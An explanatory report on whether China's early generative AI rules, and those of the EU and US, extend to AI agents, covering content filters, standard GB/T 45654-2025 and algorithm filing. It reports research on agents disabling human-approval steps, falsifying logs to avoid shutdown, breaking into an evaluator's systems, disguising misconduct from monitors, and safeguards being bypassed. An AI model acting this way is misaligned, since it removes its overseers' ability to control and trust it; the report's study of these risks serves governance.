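# Whether early generative AI rules transfer to governing more capable or autonomous systems

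## What were the early generative AI rules, and what would it mean for them to transfer?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. It became a mass product after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments wrote their first binding rules for it between 2022 and 2024. Chinese regulators acted first, telling companies what content to keep out of their products and requiring them to assess a service's security and file documents about it with the state. The European Union followed with a general law on AI in 2024, while the United States relied mostly on guidance and a presidential order.

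The officials who drafted these rules were mostly thinking of products that answer questions or make pictures. Companies now also sell systems that browse the web, run code and finish long tasks with little supervision, and the strongest models have abilities that could do serious damage if misused. Governments can write new laws for such systems or extend existing ones. How far existing laws can be extended depends on what they contain and on what has changed in the technology.

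### From chat model to agent

A chat model takes in text and returns text. A bad answer usually causes harm only after a person reads it and acts on it. An AI agent puts the same kind of model inside a loop. The developer gives the model a goal and a list of software tools, such as a web browser or a code runner. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. These requests can have effects without anyone reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models and that operate and act in an environment.

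Capability is what a system can do, which Feng and colleagues judge by scores on standard tests. Autonomy is how far the developer chose to have the system work without its user. They sort autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, the most autonomous level. To show autonomy changing on its own, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With the user as operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on demand. With the user as collaborator, it drafts a plan, the user edits the plan, and they split the work. With the user as consultant, it plans and researches by itself and comes back for feedback; the user can pause it but may have no way to take over.

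They also separate autonomy from agency, which in practice means the range of actions the system can take. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask a person has high agency and low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility belongs with agency. Whether a person must approve a payment is a choice about autonomy, but whether the money can be recovered depends on the payment itself.

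Not everyone separates capability from autonomy so clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an earlier scheme in which autonomy rises with capability, and it finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests. Capability does limit how much autonomy is sensible, since nobody gives a week's work to a model that fails after ten minutes, but it doesn't determine how much autonomy a system actually has. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) accordingly sets a maximum level of autonomy that an organisation should allow at each capability level. The capability assessment informs but does not settle the decision about how much autonomy to allow.

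Because capability and autonomy are separate, a law triggered by a capability test will miss a mediocre agent with wide permissions, and one triggered by autonomy will miss a very strong model that waits for instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without a standard measure of autonomy, which the field lacks, regulators may hold very different agents to the same standards, burdening some needlessly and leaving others under-supervised.

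### China's three instruments

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead internet regulator, drafted all three early Chinese rules. Its main job is controlling online content, and the rules reflect that focus.

The first covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which stories, videos or products a user sees. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, finds its origin in a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its readers. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a rebuttal within weeks. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. On Sheehan's reading, the party had always been able to hold some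 person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm. This worry is as much about delegation as about content, and it could also be raised about AI agents today.

A second scandal widened the rule. In September 2020 a magazine exposé reported that the algorithms of two food-delivery companies set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights to meet them. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that this article was the reason the regulation protects workers.

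The final *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by DigiChina, took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions apply to companies that use algorithms to provide information to users in mainland China, including algorithms for generating content, personalising, ranking, filtering searches, and "dispatching and decision-making". Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations", stop illegal information from spreading, and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Companies that dispatch workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest, and sellers may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that it could sway or organise large numbers of people, must also carry out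 a security assessment and file details of its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service.

The second instrument began with face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's, and it spread immediately. That August the face-swap app Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese download chart within days. The CAC issued a hasty rule on online video that autumn, then spent three years on a fuller one. Meanwhile, the technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a neutral substitute for "deepfake", and regulators adopted the term and a much broader scope.

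The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023, cover nearly everything now called generative AI, including text, speech, music, images, video and virtual scenes. They bind both the companies that offer these services and their "technical supporters". Providers must verify users' real identities, review inputs and outputs, mark generated content, and label it conspicuously where it might mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must carry out a security assessment and prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. Services that can sway public opinion must file in the system that the recommendation rules had set up. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

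Regulators signed these provisions on 25 November 2022. ChatGPT came out five days later.

On paper, the deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots, since the article on labels names "smart dialogue" services. The CAC still judged the rules insufficient. Sheehan (2023) gives four reasons in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*: officials had designed the rules around deepfakes, labels suit a fake video better than a paragraph of text, the new models were general-purpose, and the rules applied only to services delivered over the internet. The CAC published a new draft in April 2023. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August, and three of its articles matter most.

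Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate "text, images, audio, video, or other content". They do not apply to companies, universities or other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any strength and run it internally without being subject to the Measures. The list of media is also open-ended in the Chinese original, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), but every item on it is a kind of content (内容).

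Article 4 contains the content duties. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce material that, among other things, incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene, violent, or false and harmful. Some of the article's duties go beyond speech, such as requirements to take measures against discrimination and to respect intellectual property, trade secrets, and other people's physical and mental health, reputation, privacy and personal information.

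Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing, again only for services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation. The requirement therefore depends on a service's reach over the public, not on what its model could help a hacker or a chemist do.

Other articles assign responsibility. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Article 14 requires it to stop illegal output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and act against users who use the service for illegal purposes. Article 22 defines providers to include anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface, so the law may cover a company that sells model access to other companies as well as the company that offers the app. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* criticises this broad definition because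 it leaves unclear which of the two must do what.

The final text is softer than the April draft. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee, while the Measures call for effective steps to improve accuracy. The Asia Society also notes that the drafters dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after a failure and made the exemption for research and internal use explicit. Although titled "interim", the Measures are still being applied. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 services filed under them by the end of October 2026.

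Europe and America took other routes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes that proposal as organised around a system's intended purpose. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, set out its tiers: a ban on a few uses such as social scoring, checks before and after sale for risky uses such as hiring, transparency duties for chatbots, and voluntary measures for most of the rest. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, and the final Act, in force since August 2024, added duties for the models themselves. The United States first had two documents that did not bind companies, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from its standards institute, and then issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for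 Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the order's term "dual-use foundation models" alongside the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Both are legal categories specifically for the most advanced models, and China's Interim Measures have no equivalent.

### Three senses of transfer

When someone claims that an early rule "transfers" to agents or to more dangerous models, the claim could mean three things.

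Transfer could mean that the legal text covers the new system, so a regulator can apply it without amendment. It could mean that the instrument the law relies on, whether a filter, label, assessment or filing, still works on the new system. Or it could mean that the institution has gained something it can reuse, such as trained staff, working relations with companies, or a sense of which questions to ask.

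In practice, these can transfer separately, and the arrival of ChatGPT is the clearest case. The text of the deep synthesis provisions transferred almost completely, but the label, their main instrument, transferred badly, and the CAC was drafting a replacement within months. The filing system passed from one rule to the next, and the people running it were learning. In early meetings about the filings, company representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language because CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail. Sheehan considers such meetings a likely necessary step in building know-how. He is less sure how far that know-how extends, since the CAC's expertise is in online content and other ministries may have a better claim to regulate AI in other fields.

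A company that wants to avoid new duties can be right that the law's text already covers agents, even if its critics are also right that the instrument the law uses does nothing about them.

### What a rule attaches to

Much of the difference between rules that stretch and rules that don't comes from the thing each one takes hold of.

- **An output.** The rule concerns a piece of content. Labels and the banned categories of Article 4 work this way.
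- **A service.** The rule concerns a product that somebody offers. Article 17 is one example. A newer one is China's rule on humanlike companions, which according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) covers services offering sustained emotional interaction and leaves out work assistants and customer-service bots that do not.
- **A model.** The rule concerns the trained system underneath the products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a narrow definition, the trained parameters and their architecture, and warns that a blurred line between model and system puts duties on the wrong party or on nobody.
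- **An action.** The rule concerns something a system does, such as buying, deleting or dispatching. The early Chinese rules have little of this. The articles on couriers' schedules and on discriminatory pricing come closest, and both date from the recommendation rules, before anyone was regulating chatbots.
- **A developer.** The rule concerns the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers and not particular models or uses.

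Researchers disagree about what AI rules should attach to. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends attaching them to applications and their consequences, because technical markers such as model size or computing power go out of date. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a weakness of regulating uses. If people used agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, regulators who police uses would have to pursue each one separately, and the developer whose model made the frauds possible might face no consequences. The two papers identify weaknesses in different approaches, so neither refutes the other.

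### A chatbot with a browser and a payment account

Suppose a Chinese company runs a travel chatbot that answers questions about trains and hotels, and has filed the service with the CAC. A year later, the company gives the chatbot a browser and a payment account so that it can make bookings. A user asks for a cheap room in Chengdu next weekend. The chatbot's messages are all polite and lawful, but it pays for a non-refundable room on the wrong dates.

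The model is the same as before, so its capability has hardly changed, but its agency has grown a great deal. Its autonomy depends on whether the company kept a button for the user to confirm the payment.

The legal text still covers the service, because the service still generates text for the public. It is doubtful that a payment counts as "content", though a lawyer could try to rely on the broader clauses of Article 4 on people's rights and interests. The instruments transfer less well, because a content filter would find nothing to block and a label would only tell users what they already knew, that a machine wrote the messages. The institution would help somewhat, since the CAC has a file on the company and knows whom to call, but none of the seven government bodies that signed the Interim Measures is a financial regulator.

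Sorting by what a rule attaches to gives a finer picture.

| The rule attaches to | What happens when the chatbot can book and pay |
| --- | --- |
| An output | It still applies to the messages and misses the payment |
| A service | It still applies, but the company's original assessment was of a chatbot |
| A model | Nothing new triggers it, because the model is unchanged |
| An action | It applies for the first time, for instance as a duty to get approval before paying |
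| A developer | It applies if the company is large enough, whatever the product does |

The last row is complicated because the travel company probably rents its model from a bigger firm rather than training its own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers possible tests for when a company that builds on someone else's model should have duties of its own: its size, its control over the model's parameters, the cost of its modifications, or their type, such as further training or changes to safety features. A small travel company that connects the model to a browser could fall outside all of these tests, even though the browser made the bad booking possible. The booking site is another party, with its own legal regime. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same gap on online platforms, where one set of rules may govern the AI system and another the platform,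 but the harm comes from how the two work together.

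## Do limits on what a model says also limit what an agent does?

The provider's content controls, which keep banned or harmful material out of a model's training data and outputs, would not stop the travel chatbot's bad booking. The early Chinese rules rely largely on such controls, so it matters whether the chatbot is a special case.

### How content controls work

A provider can intervene at several points between the raw data and the user's screen. Before training, staff or software sample each source, reject the bad ones and delete banned passages from the rest. The simplest tool is a keyword list, used to search text for particular words. It is fast and inexpensive to run, but it flags a historian's quotation of a slogan and misses a paraphrase of it. Providers therefore add classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "violent" or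 "defamatory".

In refusal training, which comes later, people write or grade answers to risky questions, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to decline them. Once the service is running, keyword lists and classifiers scan users' messages and the model's answers and block what they detect. Finally, a label shows the audience that a machine made the content.

Data screening and refusal training shape the model itself, so any effect they have remains when the model is used in an agent. A filter works only on the channel it is connected to, so a filter on the chat window doesn't screen the commands an agent sends to a database.

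### The Chinese standard

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numbers for these methods. It was proposed by TC260, the standards committee that writes technical rules on AI security under the CAC's guidance, and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially only recommended, but according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), the newsletter of the safety organisation Concordia AI, it works as a requirement because providers must hand over their keyword libraries and test sets when they register with the regulator.

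Nearly all of its tests refer to a list of 31 risks. The first 29 broadly follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures but divide it more finely: eight risks under "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial wrongs and seven violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as those giving medical or financial information.

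The provider must then build a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, which it updates every month. It also needs a bank of questions that the model must refuse, and another of questions that it must answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs, gender and health, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

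| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, read by people | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions read by people and 1,000 scanned by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
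| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark is less lenient than it looks. A model can pass while one answer in ten contains something on the list, but the questions are designed to probe the listed risks, and the test applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. In a chat service, a filter may catch much of what remains, and a person still has to read the answer and act on it.

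Some clauses cover more than what a model says. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in them, and monitor incoming text for injection attacks, which try to take control of the model. They must repeat their safety assessment after important updates. A service for critical infrastructure, automatic control or financial information needs protection "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario". A regulator could stretch that last clause to cover many agents. But assessors check that the provider's technical plan includes such protection, and there is no pass mark for how well it must work.

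None of the tests measures what the model does when given a tool, so a provider could get a perfect score and learn nothing about how its model behaves as an agent.

An earlier version of the national standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The national standard omits that passage, as AI Safety in China points out. Removing it probably changed little in day-to-day compliance, because the 2024 document attached no test to the passage.

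### Harm without any offending text

Suppose an agent manages a software team's files. One file has a line requiring a person to approve every new release, and the agent changes the value on that line from "true" to "false".

The edit's harm comes entirely from the ordinary word "false", which a keyword list can't ban. A classifier that reads only the edited text can't tell what the line controls, and the agent may report the change politely and accurately. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) built one of the test scenarios in *Boiling the Frog* around this kind of edit. They argue that harmful text and harmful actions are related but need to be measured separately, because a model can weaken a control while giving a safe-sounding reply, and can also write something vile without changing anything.

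An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose an agent exports a customer list to a shared folder because a colleague needs it. It then opens the folder to anyone with the link, because a supplier needs another document there. Later it posts the link in a newsletter to show readers the other document. Together, these steps publish the customers' details. A filter that judges each step separately could reasonably pass all three, because the problem is visible only when the third step is considered along with the first.

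Refusal training faces a different difficulty, because it mostly teaches a model to recognise bad requests, and an agent can choose a bad way to carry out a good one. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, without having been asked to do anything forbidden, broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

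### How small error rates add up

Even where a check can recognise a bad step, long tasks give it many chances to miss one. Take a task with 100 steps, each containing something the check ought to stop, and a check that misses 1% of such steps. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one gets through is the remainder:

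1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So at least one bad step passes in 63% of these tasks. That figure assumes every step is bad, which is harsher than an ordinary task. The risk depends on how many bad steps the check has to catch, so it drops to just under 10% if only ten of the hundred steps are bad, and to 1% if only one is.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, and it can fail in either direction. Misses may cluster if a check works on most kinds of task but fails on one, so that it misses every bad step in 1% of tasks and none in the rest. The chance of at least one miss in a task is then only 1%, but those tasks go wrong throughout. Misses may also spread out, because an agent that is blocked may keep trying other routes until one passes. In the extreme case, every task contains exactly one miss, so every task has a failure even though the check still misses only 1% of bad steps on average.

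The same 1% failure rate per step is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 100% of tasks going wrong. Measuring single steps more accurately won't narrow that range. Narrowing it requires running whole tasks and checking how they end.

A safeguard that stops most single attacks can still fail against repeated ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its November 2025 update that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. In a test of single questions, the safeguard would therefore block about 93% of attacks, which would compare well with a 90% pass mark.

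### What happens when researchers test agents

*Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark for comparing models, scores the files an agent leaves behind instead of its answers. Each test puts an agent in an isolated workspace with documents such as policies, access lists and training records, and gives it three tools, for listing, reading and writing files. A simulated employee first makes ordinary requests, such as a summary or a harmless edit, and in most tests later asks for a change that would weaken a safeguard or falsify a record. A judge that combines fixed rules with another AI model then compares the files before and after. The agent fails only if a file ends up in a state the researchers defined in advance as unsafe.

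The set contains 157 such sequences, including 22 entirely harmless controls. Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. The rate ranged from 20.5% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Agents complied most often, in 93.3% of cases, with requests in the loss-of-control category, such as removing human approval from a release process. No model complied in fewer than 70% of these cases. One possible reason is that removing an approval step sounds like office administration and so seems less dangerous than a request about a weapon.

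An agent that did nothing would never make an unsafe change, so the failure rates should be read alongside the results on harmless controls. Bisconti and colleagues recorded only five refusals in 1,020 control cases, so the models' low failure rates did not come from refusing tasks indiscriminately.

Timing seemed to matter too. Agents complied less often when the risky request came in the first turn than when it followed some routine work, and compliance was highest when the request came between the third and tenth turns. A test made of single questions resembles the first-turn case and omits the routine work an agent would have done before a later request. However, the sequences with early requests were not the same as those with late ones, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Sequences with two risky requests also had the lowest failure rate of any category, 31.5%, so more risky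 requests don't always lead to more failures.

The 44.4% rate may not apply to agents in general. The models at both ends of the range are smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger models might behave differently. The judge never sees the agent's reply, so the score doesn't measure how often a model objected in words and then made the change anyway. It is also unclear what should count as a failure, because in many companies some employee does have the authority to switch off an approval step. The agent needs to know whether the person asking is that employee, and the wording of the request won't settle it. Content tests assess whether a piece of text is acceptable, but judging this action depends on a permission that may be recorded elsewhere.

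*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a study by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested how agents behave without a malicious or careless user. It put ten frontier models into dilemmas in which the agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. According to the summary in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), eight of the ten misbehaved at rates above 65%. The researchers identified two main triggers. A perceived threat of shutdown led agents to falsify logs and hide errors in order to keep running, and serving a particular person or organisation led them to bend rules for that party at the expense of wider safety.

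More reasoning ability did not reduce the misbehaviour. It changed its form, from strategic deception to openly breaking rules and giving reasons for it.

Because the researchers built every dilemma so that honest work would fail, the 65% figure reflects how agents tend to resolve a conflict, not how often conflicts arise. Most working days involve few such conflicts. The result still bears directly on refusal training, because a model can learn to decline harmful requests very reliably and still choose harm when declining would leave its own job unfinished.

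The first report from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered models from 15 leading developers in the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says that 40% of models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards, while 20% scored below 60. Honesty scores were lower, with only four models above 80 and 30% below 50. The report treats dishonesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

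By the first quarter of 2026, misuse safeguards had improved while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to the headline on AI Safety in China's May report of the results. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. A new version of the platform had come out in July, and changes in the tests may account for part of that rise.

That split is what one would expect if developers were getting better at preventing misuse, as early rules ask, without this improving loss-of-control safety. It doesn't prove this, because developers may simply have spent more effort on misuse, or loss-of-control safety may be harder to improve by any method. The honesty score also comes from MASK, a benchmark that Bisconti and colleagues place among tests of a model's responses, so part of the evidence about losing control of agents is still evidence about what models say.

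Safeguards against misuse have improved. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares attempts to get two models to help with biological misuse. The attacks ended up working about equally well, but those on the second model took around 40 times more expert effort. Progress varied greatly with the company, the kind of request, and whether the developer had published the model's parameters. Controls on what a model says can therefore be a serious obstacle for a user who wants dangerous information. An agent built on the same model may keep some of that protection when a user openly asks it for the same information.

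### Does safety training carry over?

Training can teach a model more than refusals. If a developer could give a model good judgment, and not just a list of things to decline, that judgment might still guide the model when it starts acting.

Anthropic has some evidence that training a model on what to say can also limit what it does as an agent. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and then tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. One method taught a model to advise people on ethical problems. Although giving advice is quite unlike facing a dilemma as an AI with a task to finish, the model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

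Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits.

This second finding raises a problem for the Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which suggests, among other measures, building a bank of risky test questions, using it to optimise the model, and then testing the model again. Monthly updates to the question banks make it harder for a model to succeed by learning particular answers, but the new questions are still of the same kind. A provider that follows this advice will probably raise its score, but judging by Kutasov and colleagues' results, it may not change much else. Their experiments concerned an AI's conduct in dilemmas, not banned political speech, so the comparison is only suggestive.

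Their positive result also needs caution, because near-zero misbehaviour on one fictional test is narrow evidence. People at the same company have been less hopeful about the general pattern. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, stated in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, since some training affects behaviour well beyond its examples and much of it doesn't, so developers have to test how far it generalizes in each case.

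*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data was enough to produce dishonesty across domains. The Chinese standard allows a data source in which up to 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The two percentages measure different things, and the standard also requires providers to filter the data afterwards. But the finding means that data screening has some effect on how a model later acts. Providers would have to screen for more than the 31 listed risks, since material that teaches a model to be dishonest may contain none of them.

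### Checking the action instead

Even if training can't guarantee good conduct, a provider can check what the agent does. Some of these checks build on output filters. Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG, one of several Chinese projects that AI Safety in China summarises, flags unsafe behaviour in an agent and tries to explain where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage could follow. Its developers tested it on 500 recorded agent interactions that people had verified, involving about 1,575 different tools, and report that it diagnosed failures better than much larger general models such as GPT-5.2. Such a filter can in principle catch the leaked customer list because it examines the whole sequence.

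Such monitors have to cope with agents that hide what they do. In tests by a team at Fudan University, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misconduct as legitimate behaviour. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its own work will therefore be least dependable with the most capable agents. Independent records of commands and file changes are a better source than the agent's account.

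Another project, AIR from Tianjin University, is designed on the assumption that some failures will happen. It monitors the running agent for incidents, guides it through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to block similar failures. Its developers report success rates above 90% for detecting, repairing and eradicating problems across coding, computer-use and robotic agents. However, some damage can't be repaired. An agent can restore a file from a backup, but it can't recall an email, even if AIR detects the mistake.

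The surrounding software, which developers call the harness, can also prevent an action. It controls which tools the model can use, which files it can reach and when it must stop for approval. An agent without permission to edit the release policy can't remove its requirement for human approval, however reasonable the request sounds and whatever the model learned in training.

Bisconti and colleagues ran their scenarios through several commercial and open harnesses, and the harness's effect depended on the model. Gemini stayed highly vulnerable in both harnesses they tried. Claude Haiku failed about as often in Anthropic's Claude Code as in the basic setup, with a failure rate of 24.4%. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.3's failure rate fell to 3.8%, but the model also carried out less of the harmless work.

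## What can filing and registration tell a regulator about a more capable system?

Whether an agent can remove an approval step depends largely on the permissions its developer has given it, so a regulator judging the agent needs to know those permissions. The CAC already collects information about AI products through filing (*beian*), in which a provider submits documents and a self-assessment and receives a number it must have to operate. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes the procedure in detail and compares it with the British government's register of algorithms. It draws on the rules, guidance and templates that both governments have published, and on an analysis of the public entries. It examines how the registers are designed and does not measure how well they work.

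### From submission to number

A company files through a CAC website and provides three sets of information. The first identifies the company and the employee responsible for the algorithm, with proof that this person works there. The second describes the algorithm's purpose, data sources, architecture and logic, and the company's measures against risk. The third describes the product, including each route by which users reach the algorithm, what it does on each route, how many people use it each month and how the company protects minors.

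The second block includes a security self-assessment, for which the CAC provides seven templates. Five are for algorithms that recommend, retrieve, filter, rank or schedule. The other two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve the public and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Both cover model and data security. Only the scheduling template, for software that makes delivery and other operational decisions, requires the company to evaluate those decisions.

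An agent built on a language model would presumably fall into a generative category, so its provider would write about the model's security and could leave out the quality of the agent's decisions. The CAC could easily fix this by requiring agent providers to complete both templates.

A company files just after launch, and in DigiChina's translation of the recommendation provisions, officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the materials are complete. Read literally, the provisions make filing a notification that is checked only for completeness. In practice, however, Pi and colleagues describe filing as a condition of entering the market. Some app stores won't list a new app without a number, and a company that skips the procedure risks removal of its service, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

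Large generative models go through a heavier procedure. The company also hands over its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model and prepares test accounts. Some accounts have its moderation filters switched on and others have them off, so officials can see what the model produces without them.
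2. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
3. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time, and then issues the number.

Pi and colleagues point out that the consultations and offline testing have no explicit legal basis. They also take time, although the average duration of a filing in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

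### Services and models

The result is two tracks. On the service track, officials consider how an algorithm affects users and social stability, mostly by checking paperwork online. On the model track, they examine the trained system itself, including its training data and how well the company can control it, and they test it. A chatbot that runs on its owner's own model can appear on both lists.

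Pi and colleagues say the model track is directed at technical capability, but the documents suggest a narrower aim. An official who reads a list of blocked keywords and a bank of questions about the standard's 31 risks will learn a lot about what the model might say, but almost nothing about whether it could break into a computer network.

Apps that call a model already on file can use a lighter procedure, registration (*dengji*). Local internet offices handle it, and the Guangzhou guide exempts these apps' companies from submitting a security assessment report. That makes sense if the app only gives users another way to reach the same chatbot, but less sense for agents. A travel company whose chatbot runs on a filed model would normally use the lighter procedure even if the chatbot can make bookings and payments.

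| Procedure | Who uses it | How officials review it | Size of the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | Services that recommend, rank, schedule or generate, and their technical suppliers | Procedural check online | 5,822 entries (November 2025) |
| Large-model filing | Public generative services that do more than call a filed model | Documents, consultations and tests, first provincial and then national | 1,245 services (October 2026) |
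| Registration | Apps that call a filed model | Local office records the app, with no security assessment report | 955 apps or functions (October 2026) |

### What the lists show

The 5,822 entries on the algorithm list came from 3,787 companies and other bodies. Pi and colleagues found that 67.3% of the entries were generative AI services and another 20% were generative technology for business customers. Most filers (76%) had a single entry. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19.

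DeepSeek had two entries, the first from June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. Officials therefore had DeepSeek on file early, but the public part of an entry gives only names, a category, a purpose and a number. Nobody could have told from those details that DeepSeek mattered more than thousands of other companies. Counting entries wouldn't have helped either, since Tencent's 33 reflect how many products it runs, not how strong its models are.

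At the end of 2025, the large-model list held 748 filed services and the registration list held 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026, the number of filed services had risen by two thirds, and the number of registered apps, which undergo a lighter review, had more than doubled.

For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced 133 new filings, 224 new registrations and one changed filing. One change is very few for a list of more than a thousand services, many of which must have been updated in those two months. Either companies don't treat routine updates as changes to their filings, or the CAC doesn't announce most of the changes it receives.

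Apple's case suggests that extending a service to new kinds of device can require another filing. 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reports that the company filed its Apple Intelligence service for phones in July 2026 and completed filing for tablets and laptops in November.

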